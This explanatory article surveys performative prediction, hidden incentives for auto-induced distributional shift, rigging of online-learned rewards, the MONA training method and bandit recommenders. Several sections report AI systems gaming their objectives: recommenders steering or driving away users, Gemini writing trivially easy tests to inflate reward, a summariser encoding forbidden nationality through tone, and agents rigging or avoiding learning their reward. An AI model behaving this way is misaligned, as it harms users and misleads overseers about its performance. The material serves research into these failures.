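The data often don't respond smoothly to a model's predictions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in a score near the cutoff can change whether a student gets help. In such cases a stable model may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast is wrong, and a model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between forecasting 0 and 1.

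Farina and Perdomo solve this by choosing at random among several models. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing with equal probability among the models such an algorithm produces gives a stable mixture, no matter how deployment changes the data. In the cutoff example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of the latest one gives forecasts that stay near one half. The outcomes keep switching, but no single forecast would have predicted them much better.

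Their follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number of models a company must deploy to find a stable mixture. They point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. For a convex loss and a model with $d$ parameters, their method needs roughly $d\log(1/\tau)$ deployments to come within $\tau$ of stability, while the number needed by earlier methods grew as a power of $1/\tau$. Because the number of deployments grows with $d$, the new method is practical for a credit score with ten parameters but not for a language model with billions.

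These results make stability much easier to reach, but not a better goal. The "best single model in hindsight" is the best on data that the deployed models induced, rather than on the data it would have induced itself. Bowling and Elelimy's measure of regret has the same limitation.

### Why a stable model looks faultless

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. A company can check whether its model is stable by collecting current data, fitting a new model and seeing whether the new model beats the old one. If the old model is stable, the new one won't beat it, even if some other model would perform much better once deployed.

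The coin example shows that this check can mislead. The stable model forecasts 75 percent heads and 75 percent come up, so it is perfectly calibrated and a refit changes nothing. The optimal model forecasts 83.3 percent, but 76.7 percent come up. Refitting it gives $\theta = 0.267$, which appears to reduce the loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789. Once the company deploys the refitted model, the coin's chance of heads changes and the loss rises to 0.1860. Further retraining leads to the stable model at $\theta = 0.25$.

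Accuracy and calibration on current data can't show whether a model has changed its users for the better. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that stability is a property of one model on the data it induces, whereas confirming an optimum requires comparing every model on the data each would induce. They also cite work by Oesterheld and colleagues on systems that forecast the probabilities of events. Such a system can predict perfectly and still score arbitrarily badly, because its prediction may have brought about a situation that is hard to predict.

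### When moving the world counts as reward hacking

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts. Write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}$, and let $\phi$ be the current model. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

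The first term measures learning, which is how well the new model fits the world as it is. The bracket measures steering, which is how much the loss changes because the new model shifts the data. When a company replaces the stable coin model with the optimal one, learning raises the loss by 0.0069 and steering lowers it by 0.0111, for a net reduction of 0.0042.

Ordinary retraining treats the data as fixed during each fit, so it doesn't optimize for gains from steering the data, but it can still benefit from them by accident. If the coin didn't respond to forecasts, the lowest possible loss would be 0.21. Retraining reaches 0.1875 only because the coin became more predictable. Learners rewarded over longer periods may have a direct incentive to change their users.

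The theory of performative prediction covers only the loss, but whether steering is reward hacking depends on the true objective. Suppose the coin stands for demand at a bicycle-hire firm that wants riders to use predictable stations, so that it can put bicycles where people need them. Making demand more predictable is then part of what the firm wants, so steering riders toward those stations is not reward hacking.

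For an opposite case, suppose a school gives help to students with low forecasts. Its budget is limited, so helping one student means helping another less. Let $X = 1$ stand for students with strong records and $X = -1$ for students with weak ones. The forecasts now narrow the gap between the two groups' graduation rates, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = -0.2$. With $\mu = 0.2$ as before, the stable model has $\theta = 0.167$, and 33.3 percent of the weaker students graduate. The model with the lowest loss has $\theta = 0.143$. It forecasts that 35.7 percent of the weaker students will graduate, but only 32.9 percent do.

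This second model understates the difference between the groups, so the school redistributes less help and the results stay easier to predict. The loss falls from 0.2222 to 0.2214. If the school built the system to help weaker students graduate, the change improves the proxy and harms the true objective, so the proxy meets Skalse and colleagues' condition for being hackable. The numbers are invented and the effect is small, but the example shows that a model can lower its loss by making an intervention less effective.

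### Goodhart's law and strategic users

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. They stress that performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law, since drivers who crowd onto a recommended route aren't trying to manipulate anything.

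Strategic classification studies the deliberate cases. A person with true features $x$ reports the features $x'$ that give the best result after subtracting the cost of changing them:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x'} \; u(x', \theta) - c(x', x).$$

$u$ is the benefit the person gets from the model's decision and $c$ is the cost. This rule defines a distribution map, so strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. It differs from reward hacking in that people exploit the model's measure of them, rather than the model exploiting its designers' measure of its performance. Both can happen in a product that learns from clicks, for example when creators design videos to suit a recommender while the recommender learns to promote whatever gets clicks.

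Perdomo and colleagues simulated strategic loan applicants using a sample of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. Applicants could alter three of ten features, including how many credit lines they had open. Retraining converged within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, and failed to converge when they were easy to change. A slower method, which takes a single optimisation step per deployment, also converged when the features were hard to change, although none of the settings tested met the condition in its convergence theorem. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

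### Users who respond slowly

The basic theory assumes that the data reach $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ before the next retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years. In the stateful version of the theory, which Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced, the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. A simple form is

$$Q_t = \lambda Q_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t),$$

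where $Q_t$ is the distribution of data at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the share of the population that hasn't yet responded.

A delayed response can change which model does better in a comparison. Suppose the coin has not yet responded to any forecast, and only a tenth of the remaining response arrives each week, so $\lambda = 0.9$. In the first week, the steering model, with $\theta = 0.333$, has a loss of 0.223, and the model with $\theta = 0.25$ has a loss of 0.210. The steering model's weekly loss is first lower in week 15, and its average loss since the start is first lower in week 42. A developer would therefore choose the steering model after averaging the loss over a year, but not after a two-week test. Short tests can fail to detect steering and any harm it does.

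Retraining still converges in the stateful setting if the response to the model and the influence of past data are both weak enough. The stable and optimal models are then at most $2L_z\varepsilon/(\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ now bounds both effects. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the influence of past data may hardly fade, and this limit grows without bound.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare "greedy" deployment, which releases the model after every update, with "lazy" deployment, which makes many updates on data from one version before releasing the next. Greedy deployment works well when users respond weakly to the model, but lazy deployment converges faster when they respond strongly. Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases but more data. A company that shortens its release cycle from months to hours is moving towards greedy deployment, which suits only products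 that have a small effect on users.

Models can also affect future data directly, when their outputs end up in later training sets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining a generative model this way converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

### Policies that change their environment

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to systems that act over many steps. Deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M(\pi)$, with its own rewards and its own probabilities of moving from one state to another. Write $J(\pi'; M(\pi))$ for the value of policy $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ produced. As *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines them, a stable policy and an optimal policy satisfy

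$$\pi_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; M(\pi_{\text{stable}})), \qquad \pi_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi; M(\pi)).$$

If a feed shows only short clips, its users may lose the habit of reading long articles. Showing those users short clips may well then earn the most reward, which would make the policy stable. A feed that had encouraged reading from the start might have earned more, but its policy would do badly if the company tried it on the current users.

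Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy if the environment responds mildly and the objective includes a regularising term, which plays a role similar to curvature in the earlier theorem. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that previous methods all aimed for stable policies, and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. In either case, "optimal" refers to the measured reward. If that reward is a proxy, a better algorithm will also be better at finding environments in which the proxy is easy to raise.

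Random mixtures solve this problem for prediction but not for reinforcement learning. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. Global stability compares the deployed policies with every alternative, including those that visit quite different states. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, so poor choices in rarely visited states hardly count. A suitable algorithm always reaches local stability, but Mandal constructs an environment in which no mixture of policies comes close to global stability.

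Mandal does obtain a global guarantee by also assuming a limit $\varepsilon_P$ on how much the environment's transition probabilities can vary from one policy to another. The remaining gap is then at most of order $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about a million times $\varepsilon_P$, while the highest possible value of any policy is 100. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee is informative only when $\varepsilon_P$ is below about 0.0001, so it provides very little assurance for a learner that looks far ahead unless the learner's effect on the environment is tiny.

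### How much a platform can steer

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for how much a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. They developed the idea partly for antitrust investigations, but it also bears on reward hacking, because a model can't gain by steering people it can't influence. The sensitivity condition makes this precise. When a company replaces model $\phi$ with model $\theta$, the steering term can change the loss by at most

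$$L_z\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta - \phi\|.$$

A company that knew $\varepsilon$ could use this to limit how much each update gains by moving users, but not the total gain over many updates.

### What remains unmeasured

Nobody knows the distribution map of a large product, and Kehrenberg and colleagues found no real-world dataset that records one. Building such a dataset would mean deploying many different models and waiting for people to respond to each, which would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers mostly take a fixed dataset, invent a rule for how people react, and choose the strength of the reaction, $\varepsilon$. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.01 to 80 across runs. These experiments show what happens at a given sensitivity, but they don't measure how sensitive real users are.

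The assumption that responses are weak and smooth is also doubtful. Farina and Perdomo call such assumptions "patently false in practice" because so many decisions depend on cutoffs.

Neural networks violate the convexity assumption because their loss has many peaks and valleys as a function of the weights. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions rather than its weights. This assumption is more realistic, and common losses are convex in the predictions. But it requires a stricter measure of how much the data change, under which any kind of data that occurs with one model must also occur with every other. A product that leads its users to do something entirely new would violate this requirement.

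One study tested repeated retraining on simulated loan applications with a small neural network. Rejected applicants replaced some of their features with those of a randomly chosen person. Retraining converged in the cases the study's theory covered. However, for neural networks, the theory applies to this simulation only if every applicant, however creditworthy, has at least a two-in-three chance of rejection.

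Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a field that is still mainly theorems, with no standard benchmarks. They also question whether its methods should always be used where they apply. An election forecaster could model how voters react to forecasts and publish the numbers that turn out to be most accurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against this because an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters.

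## When a learner gains by changing its users

Ordinary retraining can change a product's users by accident. It is more worrying when training favours some versions of a system because they change users. The users' drift may look the same in both cases, but in the second, training tends to select whichever changes in users raise the proxy most.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or change what readers want. Either change can raise accuracy without making the recommender any better at predicting the original readers.

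### Incentives that are present but hidden

Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive for a behaviour is present, revealed or pursued. It is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its network is too small, it has too little data or it happens not to find the behaviour.

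In the news example, the incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. An algorithm that scores each recommendation only by the next click hides this incentive, because readers leave too late to affect the score. If engineers then add a tuning process that compares versions by their accuracy after a month, they may reveal the incentive without changing the metric.

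### A game against one's past self

To test for hidden incentives, Krueger and colleagues adapted the prisoner's dilemma so that a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next reward by 1. Constant defection therefore earns −1/2 per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. If the learner gives the next reward a weight of $\gamma$, cooperation is the better choice when $\gamma > 1/2$.

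The researchers set $\gamma$ to zero, so a learner that counts only present reward should defect. Defection is the desired result because it means effects on the future play no part in learning. Cooperation corresponds to giving up some reward now to have users who bring in more reward later.

Ordinary learners almost always defected. When the researchers added population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still counted only present reward. This method tunes many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This is an outer loop, a slower process that selects among learners by their results. Larger populations cooperated more often because they contained more unusual learners to copy, and shorter intervals gave the outer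 loop more chances to select.

A companion test on prediction gave similar results. The learner had to guess two random numbers, and a deliberately bad guess at one made the other easier to predict at the next step.

Q-learning sometimes cooperated without any outer loop. This method estimates the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With no weight on future rewards, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Across 30 runs, including those five, it mostly cooperated in ten. The behaviour persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

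However, the Q-learning runs needed an unusual start. The researchers gave the learner one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and set its previous move to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore proves that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere.

### Why short-sighted learners cooperated

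One cause is selection over longer periods. If an outer loop compares rewards over several steps, it counts the reward that defectors lose later, and cooperators earn more in total. Krueger and colleagues isolated this cause with a different outer loop that adjusted learners to raise their total reward over the last $T$ steps. This loop produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected on a single step, so something else must have caused it. Krueger and colleagues propose that the cause is a correlation between a learner's past and present actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it tends to receive the higher reward that follows cooperation.

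They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. If we follow the example one step further, both defectors have defected twice in a row and earn −1/2. The three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

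The same correlation can mislead Q-learning. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the moves of each kind follow a move of the same kind. The average rewards are then

$$\text{defecting: } \tfrac12 - p, \qquad \text{cooperating: } p - 1.$$

If successive moves are unrelated, $p$ is 1/2 and defecting looks better by 1/2. Once $p$ exceeds 3/4, cooperating looks better, although defecting would still earn a higher reward at any given step.

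A product that updates gradually probably has a similar correlation. This week's version resembles last week's, which helped shape the current users. The learning algorithm could therefore credit a type of recommendation with effects that came from showing it earlier.

### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click and chose one for the top position. Users of a given type came back more often the more the top article interested them. Seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic, so some shift was certain, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would add to it.

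The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using 20 learners in each. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests shifted faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might cause more shift even without the outer loop, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more shift only above 60 percent accuracy, and with less shift at low accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the revealed incentive. If that is right, a safety test on a weak recommender could miss a problem that appears when engineers improve the recommender. The overall results depended on a fairly even initial mix of users, and on the mix changing faster than users'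 interests.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which $N$ learners run in $N$ parallel copies of the environment and each moves to a different copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, a competitor gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to select learners that do this.

Context swapping brought undesired behaviour close to the ordinary level in both unit tests, and no Q-learning run that used it became mostly cooperative. It worked less well for small populations with very frequent selection. Ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

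The method failed in the simulated news service. It had no clear effect on the extra shift from population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies became different, so a good recommendation in one was no longer good in another. A company that rotated models among countries or groups of users would probably have the same problem, since those groups differ from the start.

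### Whether A/B tests act as an outer loop

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. A company that repeatedly keeps the winner selects versions by how users respond, much as an outer loop does.

Some companies now automate much of this process. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to YouTube's ranking model. Proposals that pass offline checks go to live A/B tests, which measure their effect on the company's main business metrics. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, in which an agent designed changes to shopping recommendations and revised them after each test. It completed five rounds in eight days, each on 10 percent of traffic. Human experts screened its proposals for system-level risks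 but didn't alter them.

The Kuaishou agent weighs gains in its core metrics against losses in "guardrail" metrics, such as watch time. Its last version raised the value of sales by 4.8 percent, with a confidence interval of 2.4 to 7.3 percent. All four guardrail metrics also rose, but their confidence intervals included zero, so small declines remain possible.

A/B testing in companies could select for changing users, though this is a reasonable inference and neither system is evidence for it. The tests compare versions by their results, however those results are achieved, so a change that makes people buy on impulse can score as well as one that helps them find better products.

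But tests lasting a day or two leave little time for users' habits to change. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that a new algorithm is first tested on the mix of users that the old algorithm produced. The test doesn't measure what a version would gain by reshaping its audience over several months, which helps keep the incentive hidden.

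Reassigning users to groups for each test may also weaken the incentive, since each version would receive users whom its competitors had influenced, as in context swapping. Correlation could still matter, because users get used to a winning version after a company releases it to everyone, and they may then respond better to new versions that extend the same habits.

These inferences imply a trade-off. Longer tests detect slow harm better, but a company that selects versions by their results over many months also comes closer to the outer loop that revealed hidden incentives in the experiments.

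### Short horizons as a safeguard

If selection over longer periods can reveal an incentive to change users, one precaution is to train only on immediate reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine how this incentive depends on the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose reward counts in training. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it weakens the incentive for influence that lowers reward at first and raises it later.

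Training over a short horizon can also leave out the long-term harm of influencing users. Clickbait attracts clicks now and makes users distrust the service later. A system trained only on the next click will choose clickbait, while one trained over a longer period may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also describe a hypothetical recommender for which a longer horizon removes the incentive for clickbait but makes it worthwhile to encourage addiction.

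It can be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that ranks each video by the watch time it is likely to produce over the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The recommender picks one video at a time and makes no explicit plan, but the watch time it learns to predict depends on what it will recommend later in the session.

Each retraining updates these predictions to match the latest policy, and the next policy then picks the videos with the highest predictions. Repeating these two steps amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that finds the best long-term policy if the predictions are accurate enough. The system then effectively plans over the longest period covered by any metric it predicts. For example, in the game against one's past self, a learner would cooperate if it chose each move by its predicted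 reward over two steps. Carroll and colleagues caution that a real recommender may never reach the best long-term policy, because its predictions contain errors and users also change for other reasons.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to keep the protection of a short horizon without losing useful foresight. The method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trains each action on

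$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

and ignores all later rewards. The approval term is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The system can therefore learn plans that seem good to the overseer, but training does not reward it for finding profitable plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded valid, correct tests but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass, so it earned a high measured reward but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the reward for writing tests no longer depended on whether the code later passed them. This lowered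 the measured reward but improved the code. The researchers had prompted the model to begin as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, which makes the experiment less realistic.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot says what a user wants to hear. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may prevent the systems from learning good strategies that people don't foresee.

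The protection can also fail if approval depends on what happens after an action. In another task, the model summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen model then made, the summarising model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the extreme case, where approval depends so heavily on outcomes that MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A company that approved an assistant's answers according to whether users came back the next day would be moving towards that case.

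### Learning the reward while optimising it

A product may also change its reward function, for example by refitting a reward model to its latest user ratings. Its behaviour then affects what it is later rewarded for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it.

Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The learning process gives a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each possible reward function $R$. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, the reward function it can expect to learn is

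$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R.$$

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, from any point in the history. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, so the agent's actions can only provide evidence about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

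Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The classification depends on what the child knows about the parents:

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with equal chances of either career | Reveals a settled answer | Uninfluenceable |
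| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Can change the answer but not its probabilities | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Determines the answer | Riggable |

Suppose the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. In the riggable case, the child gets more reward by asking the mother, whose answer selects the banker function. If both functions also subtract 1 for asking her, the child still does so, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the father would be better under either function alone, by 10 to 9 for the banker and by 1 to 0 for the doctor. The child gives up 1 under either function to control which one applies.

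An agent may also avoid learning. In a grid-world version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its reward function was an equal mixture of the doctor and banker reward functions. It went straight for the banker's money without asking and scored 4.9 on the mixture but −0.1 on the correct reward function. Going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have scored 0.9. Similarly, an assistant whose reward model learns from complaints could benefit from not asking dissatisfied users for feedback.

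An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gains when its opponent wins. It is still equally likely to learn each reward function, but it will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

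Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to follow the instructions someone would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that doesn't change what the envelope would otherwise have contained. Applying the idea to a product would require estimating what its users would have wanted without it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Most products that keep learning from feedback are probably like this.

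### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. They give the user a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would start wanting to if he saw them. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. With any horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have a similar objective.

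Using Bob's earlier preferences would protect him, but that rule has its own problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that follows his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would by then object.

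There is also good reason to use people's later preferences, because people often learn from experience and judge better in hindsight. But if only Bob's final preferences count, the system can shape them so that he approves of what it did. A compromise is to use the preferences people would have developed without the system. But a teaching or therapy system would then get no credit for improving people's judgement beyond what would have happened anyway, and some undesirable influence would still be allowed.

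Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the user could come to have. In both Bob's and Derek's cases, the system would do nothing.

They also show that the mathematics can't settle whether the influence is desirable, because changing the story about Bob while keeping the same numbers can make it seem so. Krueger and colleagues' approach avoids part of this dispute because it hides the incentive to change preferences rather than rewarding a system for preserving them. People can still change their minds in response to good arguments. But designers who want a system to help people change must still decide which changes count as help.

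Data from current chat models suggest that users' immediate and later judgements can differ. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found users who had sent messages Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying the words weren't really theirs. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't learn how often people who approved of an answer later changed their minds.

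## Bandit algorithms: gaming one decision at a time

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates bandit algorithms with a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts, and researchers call the options arms. A standard bandit algorithm doesn't plan ahead, so it can't change its users by design, but its choices can still change them for the worse.

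### How a contextual bandit learns

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an algorithm for choosing articles on Yahoo's front page. At each visit, the algorithm uses features of the user and the available articles, called the context, to pick an article based on what it has learned from earlier visits. It records a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for no click, and updates its estimates for similar situations. It doesn't learn how the user would have reacted to the other articles.

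The usual measure of success is regret, the expected reward the algorithm loses by not always picking the best option:

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the option the algorithm picks at visit $t$, $a_t^*$ is the option with the highest expected reward at that visit, and $r$ is the reward. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per visit shrinks towards zero, but if it grows linearly, the algorithm keeps losing a fixed amount per visit on average.

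To keep regret low, an algorithm must balance exploitation, which means picking the option that looks best, with exploration, which means trying others to learn more about them. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, does this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In its simplest form, without context, it picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked it, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose that after 1,000 visits one headline has 90 clicks from 900 views and another has 8 clicks from 100. With $c = 2$, the first scores 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 and the second 0.08 + 0.37 = 0.45, so the algorithm shows the second. Its bonus shrinks each time the algorithm shows it.

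### Two items and a shrinking audience

The update uses only the click on the current visit, so whether the user returns the next day does not affect the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training on immediate reward alone removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. A standard bandit therefore has no incentive to change its users for the sake of later reward, although an outer loop that tunes it on longer-term results could introduce one.

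A hypothetical example shows how it can still do harm. A service shows each user one item a day, and the choice of item affects whether the user comes back. If users click with probability $q$ and return with probability $p$, a user averages $q/(1-p)$ clicks before leaving.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of returning next day | 97% | 99% |
| Average views per user | 33.3 | 100 |
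| Average clicks per user | 3.3 | 8 |

The bandit learns to show A because A gets more clicks per view. Suppose the service gains 1,000 new users a day and has always shown B, which would give it 100,000 daily users and 8,000 daily clicks. If it switches entirely to A, daily clicks jump to 10,000 on the first day but are below 8,000 by the thirteenth. Total clicks since the switch stay ahead of what B would have produced until the twenty-seventh day. Eventually the service has about 33,300 daily users and 3,330 daily clicks.

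The click rate on the dashboard rose from 8 to 10 percent and stayed there, because the dashboard averages only over users who are still present. The bandit's regret also looks low. If its estimates match the true click rates and $c = 2$, UCB shows B about 43,000 times in the first million views, for a regret of about 860 clicks. If the true objective is a service that people keep using, the bandit is reward hacking, even though it does not plan ahead.

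A test on recorded data could miss the problem too. Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on a log of more than 33 million events from traffic where Yahoo had picked articles at random. The algorithm got 12.5 percent more clicks than a bandit that didn't use context. The test treats visits as independent, so an algorithm can't drive away visitors in the log.

One remedy is to count reward over a user's whole stay. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) treats each policy as an option and a user's total clicks as its reward. In its model, however, users leave only after failing to click, so clicks and retention tend to favour the same items. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) allows the two to conflict, because each item brings in revenue and separately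 changes the user's satisfaction, which determines how likely the user is to return. The paper shows that making it harder to win back lost users can increase engagement, because the most profitable policy then does more to keep users satisfied.

### Options the bandit stops showing

A bandit algorithm gets reward data only for the options it shows, so an early mistake can last. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose it tries two headlines once each, and by bad luck only the worse one gets a click. The better headline's average is now zero and the worse one's will stay above zero, so the algorithm never shows the better one again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a two-option example in which a greedy algorithm gets stuck on the wrong option with probability 1/4.

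Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a greedy algorithm can get stuck on an inferior option. They define a decoy as a false but possible set of reward rates that gives the correct rate for an inferior option and would make that option the best. Suppose the true click rates are 10 percent for A and 8 percent for B, and the algorithm can't rule out a rate of 5 percent for A. Once it estimates A's rate at 5 percent, it shows only B, and the 8 percent it observes matches its estimate for B.

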